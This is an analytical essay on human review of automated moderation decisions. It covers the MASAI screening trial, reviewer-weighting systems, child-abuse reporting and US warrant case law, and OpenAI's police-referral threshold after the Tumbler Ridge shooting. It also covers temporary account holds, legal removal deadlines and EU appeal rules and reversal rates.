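In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that the software gave each scan a risk score, and that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a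 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% cut in workload that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University presents this as 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully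 worse on this measure, but does not show that it was better.

The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial compared one or two radiologists who had that help with two who didn't. It doesn't show that one unaided radiologist would have been enough.

Moderation teams could copy MASAI by reserving second reviews for the cases most likely to need them, but they would need a different score. MASAI's software estimated the risk of cancer, whereas a platform has to estimate the chance that a proposed ban is wrong. If the platform relied on its classifier's confidence instead, satire wrongly flagged with high confidence would get only one reviewer, even though it needs a second.

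Screening programmes also learn about many of the cancers they miss, because these usually cause symptoms or show up at a later screening. A platform, by contrast, may never hear again from someone it wrongly banned. Platforms also face spammers who change how their content looks to fool the software, which tumours don't do. A platform that adopted this approach would have to keep sending a random sample of apparently easy cases to two reviewers to find out what single review was missing.

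### Weighting reviewers by their record

A majority vote treats all reviewers as equally reliable. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues described CLARA, a system Facebook had built to account for differences between reviewers. For each reviewer, it estimated a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gave each label to items of each true type. Nobody knew the correct label for most items, so the system estimated the correct labels and the reviewers' accuracy together, using the reviewers' labels and any available classifier scores.

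A simplified example shows why the record matters. Anna approves 95% of justified bans and 5% of unjustified ones. Ben and Carla each approve 70% of justified bans and 30% of unjustified ones. Anna rejects a ban that Ben and Carla approve. If half of such proposals are justified and the reviewers' errors are independent, the odds that this one is justified are:

(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.29

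That is a probability of about 22%, so the ban is probably wrong even though the majority approved it. If 90% of proposals are justified, the same three votes give a probability of 72%, which is still far too low to justify closing an account.

Facebook used CLARA's confidence estimates to decide when to ask for another review. Nguyen and colleagues reported that this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. Their accuracy curve came from simulated answers and mistakes, so it is weaker evidence of how much the system improved real decisions.

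Weighting can't correct a mistake that every reviewer makes. A system that learned only from reviewers' labels would probably have been almost certain of the wrong answer after 40 matching decisions on the Knin cartoon. It might also have rated a lone dissenter as less accurate. The specialists' blind checks described earlier can reveal such a mistake only if the specialists don't make it too.

Meta's later paper *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes* describes Theodon, a system that addresses part of the problem by letting each reviewer's estimated accuracy vary with a classifier's score for the item. Meta used it to measure how common violations were and to monitor reviewers' performance, not to decide individual bans.

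It isn't clear whether Meta still uses CLARA. The company audits a sample of reviewers' decisions, partly to find gaps in its policies, according to Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. Before Meta lets an AI system make real enforcement decisions, it compares the system's choices with those of its most experienced reviewers. Researchers have also looked for ways to identify cases that need several reviewers. *Venire* (2024), a panel review system for community moderators, uses a model to predict which comments moderators will disagree on. Such a model could help with borderline insults, but it wouldn't have flagged the Knin cartoon, because the moderators agreed on it.

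### A second person or a better first review

A company can measure how often its reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two people separately judge 200 planted closures that are all unjustified, and each wrongly approves 20. If their errors were independent, they would both approve about 2 closures. If they both approve 11, the correlation between their errors is about 0.5. The formula is ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)), where e is the share each reviewer approves and b is the share both approve.

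If the correlation between reviewers' mistakes is low, most of the mistakes are individual lapses, which a second reviewer will catch. If it is high, the company should look at the shared mistakes before hiring anyone. If reviewers couldn't see the conversation thread, they need to be shown it, and if a rule was ambiguous, the company needs to rewrite it.

Giving the first reviewer more time can work better than adding a second. Suppose a review takes eight minutes, and another eight would let her read the whole thread and ask the user for an explanation. If that halves her error rates from 10% to 5%, she does better than two reviewers who each spend eight minutes and must both approve a ban. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, those two let through 5.5% of unjustified bans and block 14.5% of justified ones. If the extra time only lowers her error rates to 8%, the second reviewer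 prevents more wrongful bans, and the company has to decide whether that is worth blocking more justified ones. It can find out how the options compare by trying both on planted cases.

Actions that an insider might abuse need a second reviewer, whatever the tests show. A second reviewer catches more honest mistakes when she knows something the first can't easily find out. If a ban depends on a joke in a dialect the first reviewer doesn't speak, eight minutes with someone who speaks it will help more than another hour with the file.

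## Reports to police and child-protection bodies

A company can reopen an account it wrongly closed, but it can't take back a report to the police. Officers who receive the report decide whether to search a home, seize computers or arrest someone, and they may act before the user knows about the accusation. Reporting is therefore the clearest case for human approval, and one of the few decisions in which Meta has publicly promised to keep people involved.

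The most important reports concern child sexual abuse material and threats to life. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Lawsuits against OpenAI concern whether companies must also warn the police about a possible attack.

### From a file match to a search warrant

US companies send reports of abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. Federal law doesn't require companies to search for the material, but many do. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Google does it. Trained reviewers open suspicious files, and when they find apparent abuse material, Google reports the file and adds its hash to a matching bank. When a new upload matches, a reviewer sometimes opens it before Google reports it, and sometimes Google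 reports it unopened. Google states in each report whether a reviewer opened the file first.

In September 2019, a user uploaded 156 files to Google Drive, and all of them matched. A reviewer opened 31 and confirmed that they showed apparent abuse. Google sent all 156 to the National Center, where an employee opened the same 31 and forwarded the report to the wrong county in Virginia. The report stayed there for about half a year before an investigator traced the internet address to a house in Chesapeake.

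A Google report that correctly identified illegal files led police to search a house in October 2020, after watching it for four months. A married couple lived there with children aged 8 and 13. Police seized ten devices and found no abuse material on them. The couple's 21-year-old son, Nico Lowers, had recently moved out. Officers later found abuse material at his new apartment, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. A reviewer who approves a report has to expect consequences for people other than the user, even when the report is accurate.

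### Why it matters who opened the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they learn nothing materially new. In the leading case, from 1984, freight company employees found white powder in a damaged package and called in a federal agent. By the same reasoning, an officer can generally open a file without a warrant if a Google employee has already opened it. Appeals courts disagree about whether the officer needs a warrant when only software has checked the file.

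In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported a man's email attachments because their hashes matched images its employees had viewed earlier. Nobody at Google or the National Center opened the attachments. An officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described them in applications for warrants to search the man's email account and home. The court held that the officer had gone further than Google's search and vacated the conviction. The Second Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), although it thought a match might well justify a warrant.

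The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026. Google had found four illegal files in a man's email accounts, three through human review and one through a match. The court treated the match as a private search because an employee had judged the same image before and the officer learned nothing important by looking again. According to *CA11*, a post on a Fourth Amendment law site, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already accepted this argument, citing the "near-perfect accuracy" of matching.

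| Appeals court | Case | Can police open a matched but unopened file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (2026) | Yes |

The disagreement is partly about what a match proves. The Eleventh Circuit described a system in which any change to a picture changes its hash, so two files with the same hash are the same file. But in *Lowers*, a Google manager said the company's system finds "exact or very similar" images. The UK regulator's distinction between exact and approximate matching also matters here, because nobody has judged a picture that is only similar to one already reviewed. The Fourth Circuit also noted that it had no evidence of how often Google's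 software matched different files or how accurately Google's reviewers applied the legal definition.

Prosecutors don't always lose a case when a company reports a file without opening it. The detective in *Lowers* broke the law by opening three files that nobody at Google or the National Center had viewed, but the court upheld the conviction because the evidence against Lowers came to light months later, through several intervening events. Police can avoid this dispute if the company opens each file before reporting it. Yahoo's policy, according to the Eleventh Circuit, was to have a person review every file it reported.

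Manual review on that scale is affordable for the largest companies. Meta's platforms send 2 million or so child exploitation reports in a quarter, and checking them at two minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, the work of roughly 130 full-time reviewers. The stronger objection is that manual review would harm both the reviewers, who would have to look at known abuse images again and again, and the children in those images, because each viewing is another intrusion on them.

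Congress would have trouble requiring such checks, because the private-search doctrine covers only searches by people who aren't acting for the government. A defendant could argue that a company forced by law to open his files was acting for the government.

### The EU's temporary rules

The EU makes human review a condition of some reports. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so email and messaging services need an exemption before they can scan for abuse. A temporary exemption from 2021, which lawmakers extended once, was due to expire on 3 April 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament wanted any further extension to limit the search for new material and grooming to cases where someone had made a concrete report. Talks with national governments failed. Members then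 rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption lapsed.

The gap lasted nearly four months. EU lawmakers completed a replacement on 23 July, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and audio.

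Under the replacement, a service that relies on the exemption must not report previously unidentified material or suspected grooming "without prior human confirmation". A match with a known image doesn't need this confirmation, presumably because someone has already verified the original. The regulation doesn't specify how long reviewers must spend, what training they need or how much of the conversation they must see.

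The requirement covers the fastest-growing part of the work. Reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200-fold in three years and reports of grooming twelvefold, according to European Commission figures in CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The figures don't show how many of the reports were accurate.

### Medical photographs and a police file

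Human review failed to catch a well-known mistake that Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in 2022. In February 2021, a San Francisco father noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the photographs to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them as possible abuse, and the company disabled his account and reported him.

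The father explained the infection in his appeal, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost years of emails and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. The father later sent Google the police report, but the company kept the account closed.

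Google defended its decision, telling the New York Times that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures and that a later check of the account had turned up a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The reviewers may have applied the policy carefully to what they could see, but they apparently didn't have the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis, either of which would have changed the meaning of the photographs.

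The EU's human confirmation rule would not have helped the father, since Google's reviewers had already looked at the material. Asking him first might have, but a company can't safely do that routinely, because an actual abuser would have time to destroy evidence or threaten the child. Reviewers also have limited freedom to give someone the benefit of the doubt, because the Fourth Circuit reads the duty to report "apparent" abuse material as covering debatable images too.

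Closing the account was a separate choice from filing the report. Google could have frozen the account, kept the data, left the phone number working and waited for the police to finish. It could also have treated the police finding as new evidence in the appeal. A company that files reports under a broad legal duty will report some innocent people, so it needs a way to reverse its penalties when investigators clear someone.

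### The quality of automated reports

Little public data shows how often automated reports are right. In February 2026, the Guardian reported complaints from American child abuse investigators that Meta's AI moderation was sending them large numbers of useless tips. The investigators have to read these tips, so their complaints are useful evidence, but the complaints don't provide an error rate. A 2024 law also widened what companies must report, so AI may not account for all of the increase in tips.

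An accurate report can still be useless to police. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the National Center hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material in data gathered for training AI. The reports left out where the files came from, so investigators had no one to look for. A human approver should therefore check whether a report gives police enough to act on, as well as whether the file is illegal.

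The EU regulation may produce better figures. Companies that use the exemption must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the rules took effect. The figures will depend on how companies count errors. A count based only on successful complaints would miss people who never learned that a company had reported them.

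### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

A violent conversation with a chatbot is harder to judge than a match with an image already found illegal, because the user may be planning violence, writing fiction or venting. OpenAI described its process in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*. When software detects a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, it sends the conversation to a small team trained in the company's usage policies, whose members can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

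At that time OpenAI did not refer users who were only at risk of harming themselves, citing their privacy. The process required a person to review a case before it went to the police, but the word "may" allowed the company not to report a case even when it met the company's own test.

### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account and didn't contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school.

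People had reviewed the account before OpenAI closed it. According to British Columbia's legal complaint, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the reviewers concluded that the account holder posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but the company's leaders declined. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports a similar claim by plaintiffs suing the company, who put the number of reviewers at two. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a police referral, which it has described as an "imminent and credible" risk.

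The attack came almost eight months after the flag, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could not have called it "imminent" in June. A threshold of imminence suits emergency calls but works badly for someone who is becoming dangerous over several months, when police or health workers might have the most time to help.

OpenAI told Canadian ministers in late February that it had already loosened its referral criteria "several months ago". Under the new criteria, a user might qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The company did not tell Global News exactly when the change took effect, so it isn't clear whether anyone could have reconsidered the closed account under the new criteria before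 the shooting.

Closing the account also hadn't stopped her from using ChatGPT. After police named her, OpenAI found a second account and promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and said that mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he hadn't seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter regretting that the company hadn't alerted the authorities.

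Canadian officials have since put pressure on OpenAI. Solomon told the company to strengthen its safeguards, and it was also asked to review earlier flagged cases that it might need to report (CityNews, *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national standard for reporting by AI companies. The province sued OpenAI in September, and its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI is also challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

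In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting. It argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, since neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the company also claims free speech protection for conversations with AI, comparing them to books and video games. The lack of any mention of the school weakens the claim that OpenAI could have predicted this attack. It is less relevant to whether the police should have known about her, because OpenAI's revised criteria no longer require a named target.

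On 3 December, the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she set 8 December for filing the complaints publicly, with only instructions for making weapons and one person's name redacted. The conversations should help outsiders judge whether the reviewers or the leaders who allegedly overruled them had the stronger case.

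### A needless visit or a missed attack

A company that decides whether to call the police can make two serious mistakes.

| | Needless police visit | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The user and anyone who lives with them | The victims and their families |
| What can be undone | Police can close the case, but not undo a search or an arrest | Nothing |
| Who finds out | The user, often without learning what caused the visit | Everyone, if someone connects the attack to the account |
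| Pressure on the company | Usually little | Lawsuits, political pressure and publicity |

The argument for a lower threshold starts from the size of the harm. Let V be the harm of a needless visit, H the harm of an attack, and s the chance that a warning lets police prevent it. A referral does more good than harm when the probability of an attack is above:

V / (V + sH)

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit and a warning prevents one attack in ten, the threshold for referral is about a 0.1% chance of an attack. At that threshold, OpenAI would refer people who were almost certainly harmless, and police would make about 10,000 needless visits for every attack prevented.

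Police may also know things that a company can't, such as earlier calls to the same address or a recent gun purchase. A conversation that looks ambiguous alone could be alarming alongside that information, and only a referral brings the two together. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. That may be true, but it is a judgment made in hindsight about one account known to have belonged to a killer. To judge the threshold fairly, a court or regulator would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and what their owners went on to do.

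Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stronger reporting to produce more wrongful flags. He told CityNews that automated reports of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed a child in the bath. He argued that any system for detecting violence has to distinguish role-play and fantasy from serious intent. A police visit can also be dangerous when officers arrive expecting an armed attacker and find a frightened or mentally ill person. And if people believe that a chatbot will report violent thoughts, some who might have accepted advice to seek help will stop mentioning them.

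More reports can make the police less likely to find an attacker. Suppose officers can properly investigate 100 warnings a month. With a high threshold for reporting, a company sends them 100, one of which concerns a real attacker, and they investigate it. With a lower threshold, the company sends 1,000, two of which concern real attackers. If officers choose 100 at random, they have only about a one in five chance of investigating at least one of the two. In practice they would start with the most worrying cases, but they could identify those only if the reports included the surrounding conversation and the reviewer's reasons.

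There is a strong case for a threshold below OpenAI's old one, which required violence to be imminent and so ruled out warnings that police might have had months to use. The formula's 0.1% threshold is too low because it leaves out the limits on police time and the people who would stop seeking help. A more workable rule would not require imminent violence but would still require specific signs of intent, such as preparations or repeated threats against real people. The company could tell police that the danger isn't immediate, so they could start by checking their records or asking a mental health worker to make contact.

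The approval process has to guard against both mistaken reports and mistaken decisions not to report. For urgent threats, the second reviewer should check the report right after the first sends it, so that neither can block a warning and the company can correct any error while police are still deciding what to do. A named person should also be responsible for any decision not to report. If reviewers recommend a referral and a manager refuses, the log should record the manager's name, the reasons and a date to revisit the case.

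## Human review after the action

A temporary hold is an automatic action that ends unless a named reviewer confirms it within a fixed period. It can freeze an account, as in the time-limited freeze described earlier, or hide a single post, such as one that gives a woman's home address and urges followers to go there that night.

### How a temporary hold works

A 24-hour hold on an account could work like this:

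1. The software applies the lightest restriction that stops the harm. For a threat, it might hide the post and block new ones while the user can still log in and download their data.
2. The user receives a notice with the post, the rule, the time the hold ends and a box for a reply.
3. The case joins a priority queue, sorted by danger and time remaining.
4. A reviewer confirms the action, replaces it with a lighter one or lifts it.
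5. If nobody has decided after 12 hours, the system alerts a more senior person.
6. If nobody has decided after 24 hours, the hold lapses, unless the person on call renews it to protect someone.

The software must not start a new hold on the same evidence, since that would amount to renewing the old one.

The main difference between a temporary hold and a permanent automatic closure is that the hold ends if nobody does anything, while the closure stays in force until the user appeals and wins. Suppose software acts against 1,000 accounts, 100 of them innocent, and reviewers wrongly confirm one unjustified action in ten. With a 24-hour hold, 90 innocent users get their accounts back within a day and 10 lose them. With permanent closure, if half the innocent users appeal and reviewers take a week, 45 recover their accounts and 55 never do. Over the first year, innocent users lose about 3,700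 days of access under the hold and 20,400 under permanent closure.

The hold takes more staff time. At eight minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 takes 133 hours. If one in ten of the guilty users also appeals, reviewing only the appeals takes about 19 hours. If a company has too few reviewers, many holds will lapse and real violators will return to the service, so it should track how often holds lapse.

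German courts have given companies another reason to distinguish emergencies from ordinary closures. The Regional Court of Berlin ruled in July 2025 that Meta could be abusing its market dominance if it deactivates an Instagram account without first hearing the user, except in urgent cases, according to LHR's *Instagram account blocked*. Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) held in *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026) that a network's terms on removing posts and blocking users are void if they include no binding procedure for hearing the user. It also held that a company that permanently deactivates an account must prove it had good cause. A short hold gives the company time to hear the user and collect that proof.

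### Removal deadlines

Some laws give platforms only hours to remove a post.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Human check by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | One hour | An order from a national authority | Not required before removal |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person in an intimate image, or their representative | Not required |
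| India's rules, as amended in February 2026 | Three hours for official orders, two for complaints about intimate images | An order from a court or authorised official, or a complaint | Not required before removal |

The EU's one-hour limit is the shortest, but it applies to posts that a public authority has already judged, so the platform mainly has to find the post and disable access. If the order contains an obvious error, the platform can ask for a correction, and the hour starts only when it receives one. The regulation is stricter when a platform looks for terrorist content with its own tools. If authorities have required the platform to take special measures, any technical ones need safeguards, particularly human oversight and verification. The platform must also keep removed material for six months so it can restore a post after a successful challenge.

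Under the Take It Down Act, the person requesting removal must identify the image and state in good faith that they didn't consent to its publication. No official examines the request before it reaches the platform, which then has 48 hours to remove the image. That is enough time for a human check, but the platform needs weekend staff because a request that arrives on Friday evening must be handled by Sunday evening. The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, and doesn't require them to offer the poster an appeal, so the safest course for the company is to remove whatever someone reports. It would be fairer to hide the image at once and use the remaining time to check that the request is complete and concerns the right picture.

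India's previous limits were 36 hours for official orders and 24 for intimate images. A two-hour limit makes it difficult to review complaints before acting, at any scale. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each complaint can finish only 15 in that time, so if 40 arrive together, 25 will be late. India's rules call for large platforms to have people oversee the automated tools they use to search for certain material, including through periodic reviews, but not for a person to review each case.

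All these deadlines apply to content, so a platform can meet them by disabling the post and leave the account decision to a reviewer who has more time.

### Who may decide an appeal in the EU

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small companies, to give users at least six months to complain about moderation decisions, free of charge. It covers removals, suspensions, account closures and refusals to remove a reported post. If a complaint shows that a penalty was unjustified, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

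Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions solely by automated means. Because the ban applies to the decisions themselves, the more natural reading is that a person must contribute to each one, although a platform might argue that supervising the software and checking samples is enough. Software could still collect the evidence or suggest an answer. Article 20(6) doesn't set a minimum review time or require that someone new take the case. It probably doesn't help people banned from a private chatbot, because Article 20 covers services that spread users' posts to the public.

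Human review of every complaint looks feasible, even for a very large platform. TikTok received about 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website of platforms' own EU reports. Reviewing them all would take about 250 full-time staff at one minute per complaint, or about 1,240 at five minutes. The larger number is a third of the human moderators TikTok later reported for the EU.

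Regulators have enforced other parts of Article 20 more visibly than paragraph 6. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge decisions effectively, because users couldn't explain their appeals or add evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

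The Commission ended that part of the case on 30 November 2026 by making Meta's commitments legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box for the user's explanation and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. These changes could help someone show that a hacker posted the offending material, but only if the person or system handling the appeal considers the explanation. Press accounts of the commitments don't mention any promise about human review.

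Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X's complaint system in November 2025. It is examining whether users can appeal when X refuses to remove something, whether X tells them the outcome and their right to appeal, and whether the system is easy to use. The listed questions don't include who or what decides the complaints. In Germany, the national regulator has opened 26 proceedings under the DSA, several of them about complaint handling or the duty to give reasons, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*.

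The Commission's €120 million fine against X, its first on a very large platform under the DSA, rested on articles other than Article 20(6). *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status, too little to check someone's identity properly. For Article 20(6), the Commission could similarly ask platforms how long their staff spend on each complaint. By early December 2026, however, no regulator appeared to have publicly penalised a platform for letting software decide complaints alone.

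### Complaints about Meta's bans

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal. In March 2026, Meta marked their Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had almost a million followers, for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal a week later and said she couldn't request another review, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas en Facebook* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times investigation.

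Athenia Rodney's group, JuneteenthNY, commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In 2025, Meta closed six of her personal and business accounts and accused her of sharing child exploitation material. Meta told her in a notice that "our technology" had found a violation and taken action. Rodney lives in Atlanta, and Meta had recently warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of it worked. Sponsors who looked at her replacement account saw 500 followers and doubted that the group had existed for 17 years.

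The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta replied that it had closed two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. Meta considered those bans correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules, but it restored both accounts. Its spokesman said that older AI moderation tools had made all five bans, and that the newer ones make fewer mistakes than its staff.

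Meta has therefore confirmed that software made the original decisions. Whether a person or software rejected Hanson's appeal isn't publicly known, and the reply about older tools concerns only the bans, not the appeals. If a person rejected it, human review failed to correct a ban that Meta later called a mistake. If software decided alone, Meta may have broken Article 20(6), since the Hansons live in the EU.

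A quick rejection is better evidence of a poor review than of an automated one, because a person could also reject an appeal quickly without reading much. Many users nevertheless infer from the speed that no person was involved. Jasmine Ault, of Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. Ault could reach only AI chatbots afterwards, but the chatbot that answers support questions may not be the system that decides appeals.

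Levi Beers, another banned user, wrote in a comment published by the Oversight Board that his appeal felt like "a second automated step." He acknowledged that he couldn't verify other users' reports. He said Meta hadn't given him a reference number. With one, a regulator could ask Meta for the log entry and find out whether a person had reviewed the case.

Users of other platforms face the same uncertainty. In 2026, TikTok removed a video in which the British fact-checker Full Fact explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, then rejected Full Fact's appeal. TikTok restored the video after Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). TikTok said automated systems had flagged the video, but Full Fact still didn't know whether a person had watched it before TikTok rejected the appeal.

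By July 2026, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. The total later passed 66,000, according to El HuffPost's *La IA de Meta borró miles de cuentas por error*. The petition is good evidence that many people are dissatisfied, but it doesn't show how many bans were wrong. Its organiser, People Over Platforms, also offers account recovery services and may benefit from the attention. The five accounts in the New York Times report can't be used to estimate an error rate either, because journalists chose them.

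Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on platform safety, proposed stronger rules to the Oversight Board in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*. They recommend human review before a company permanently bans an established account run by a person. They accept automatic bans for accounts that abusers create in bulk, because a script can open hundreds of accounts a second and no team could review them all. They also want lighter penalties first and a portal where banned users can follow their appeals. The exception for bulk accounts would help with spam, but the company would need a clear test for "established", since a hacker or spammer can also take over an old account.

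### What a reversal rate measures

A reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a platform or outside body overturns. EU users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In the second half of 2025, the rate was 39% for the large platforms that reported outcomes. TikTok reversed 46.2% of complaints, Amazon 67.1% and YouTube 9.6% (*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*).

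TikTok's figure and its claim that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct could both be true, because few people appeal and those who do aren't a random sample. The table shows two invented platforms that each remove a million posts and decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
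| Appeals against valid removals | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Reversal rate | 46% | 46% |
| Share of removals that were correct | 97.6% | 76% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but only one in 20 of its wronged users appeals, compared with half at Platform A. Its users might not understand the notice or have given up on appeals. The number of reversals sets a minimum for errors, since 12,000 correct reversals mean at least 1.2% of the million removals were wrong. To estimate the total, the platform has to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

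A low reversal rate could also mean either that YouTube makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. If the same classifier decides both the removal and the appeal, it will tend to repeat its errors, which lowers the rate. The Oversight Board doesn't consider this an effective appeal. YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, which may discourage valid appeals as well as bad ones.

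Some reversals respond to new evidence rather than correct a mistake in the original decision, such as when a seller sends an invoice the marketplace hadn't seen or a hacked user proves who she is. Complaints under Article 20 can also concern posts that a platform left up, so a reversal may mean removing a post. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal posts it reported, even though it filed an internal complaint after each refusal.

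### Independent review outside the platform

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. From April 2025 to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the disputes where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The rate was 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts that platforms had left up.

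The Dublin body examined the content in fewer than 3,000 disputes. In another 7,378, the platform didn't provide the material, so the body ruled for the user by default. These default rulings don't show that the platform's decision was wrong, and including them would raise the share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%. The 85.5% loss rate in platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 also doesn't separate defaults from decisions on the evidence. For the first half of that year, before the Dublin body's default rulings had accumulated, heise online's *50 million times right* reports that users won 52% of more than 1,800 disputes across all such bodies.

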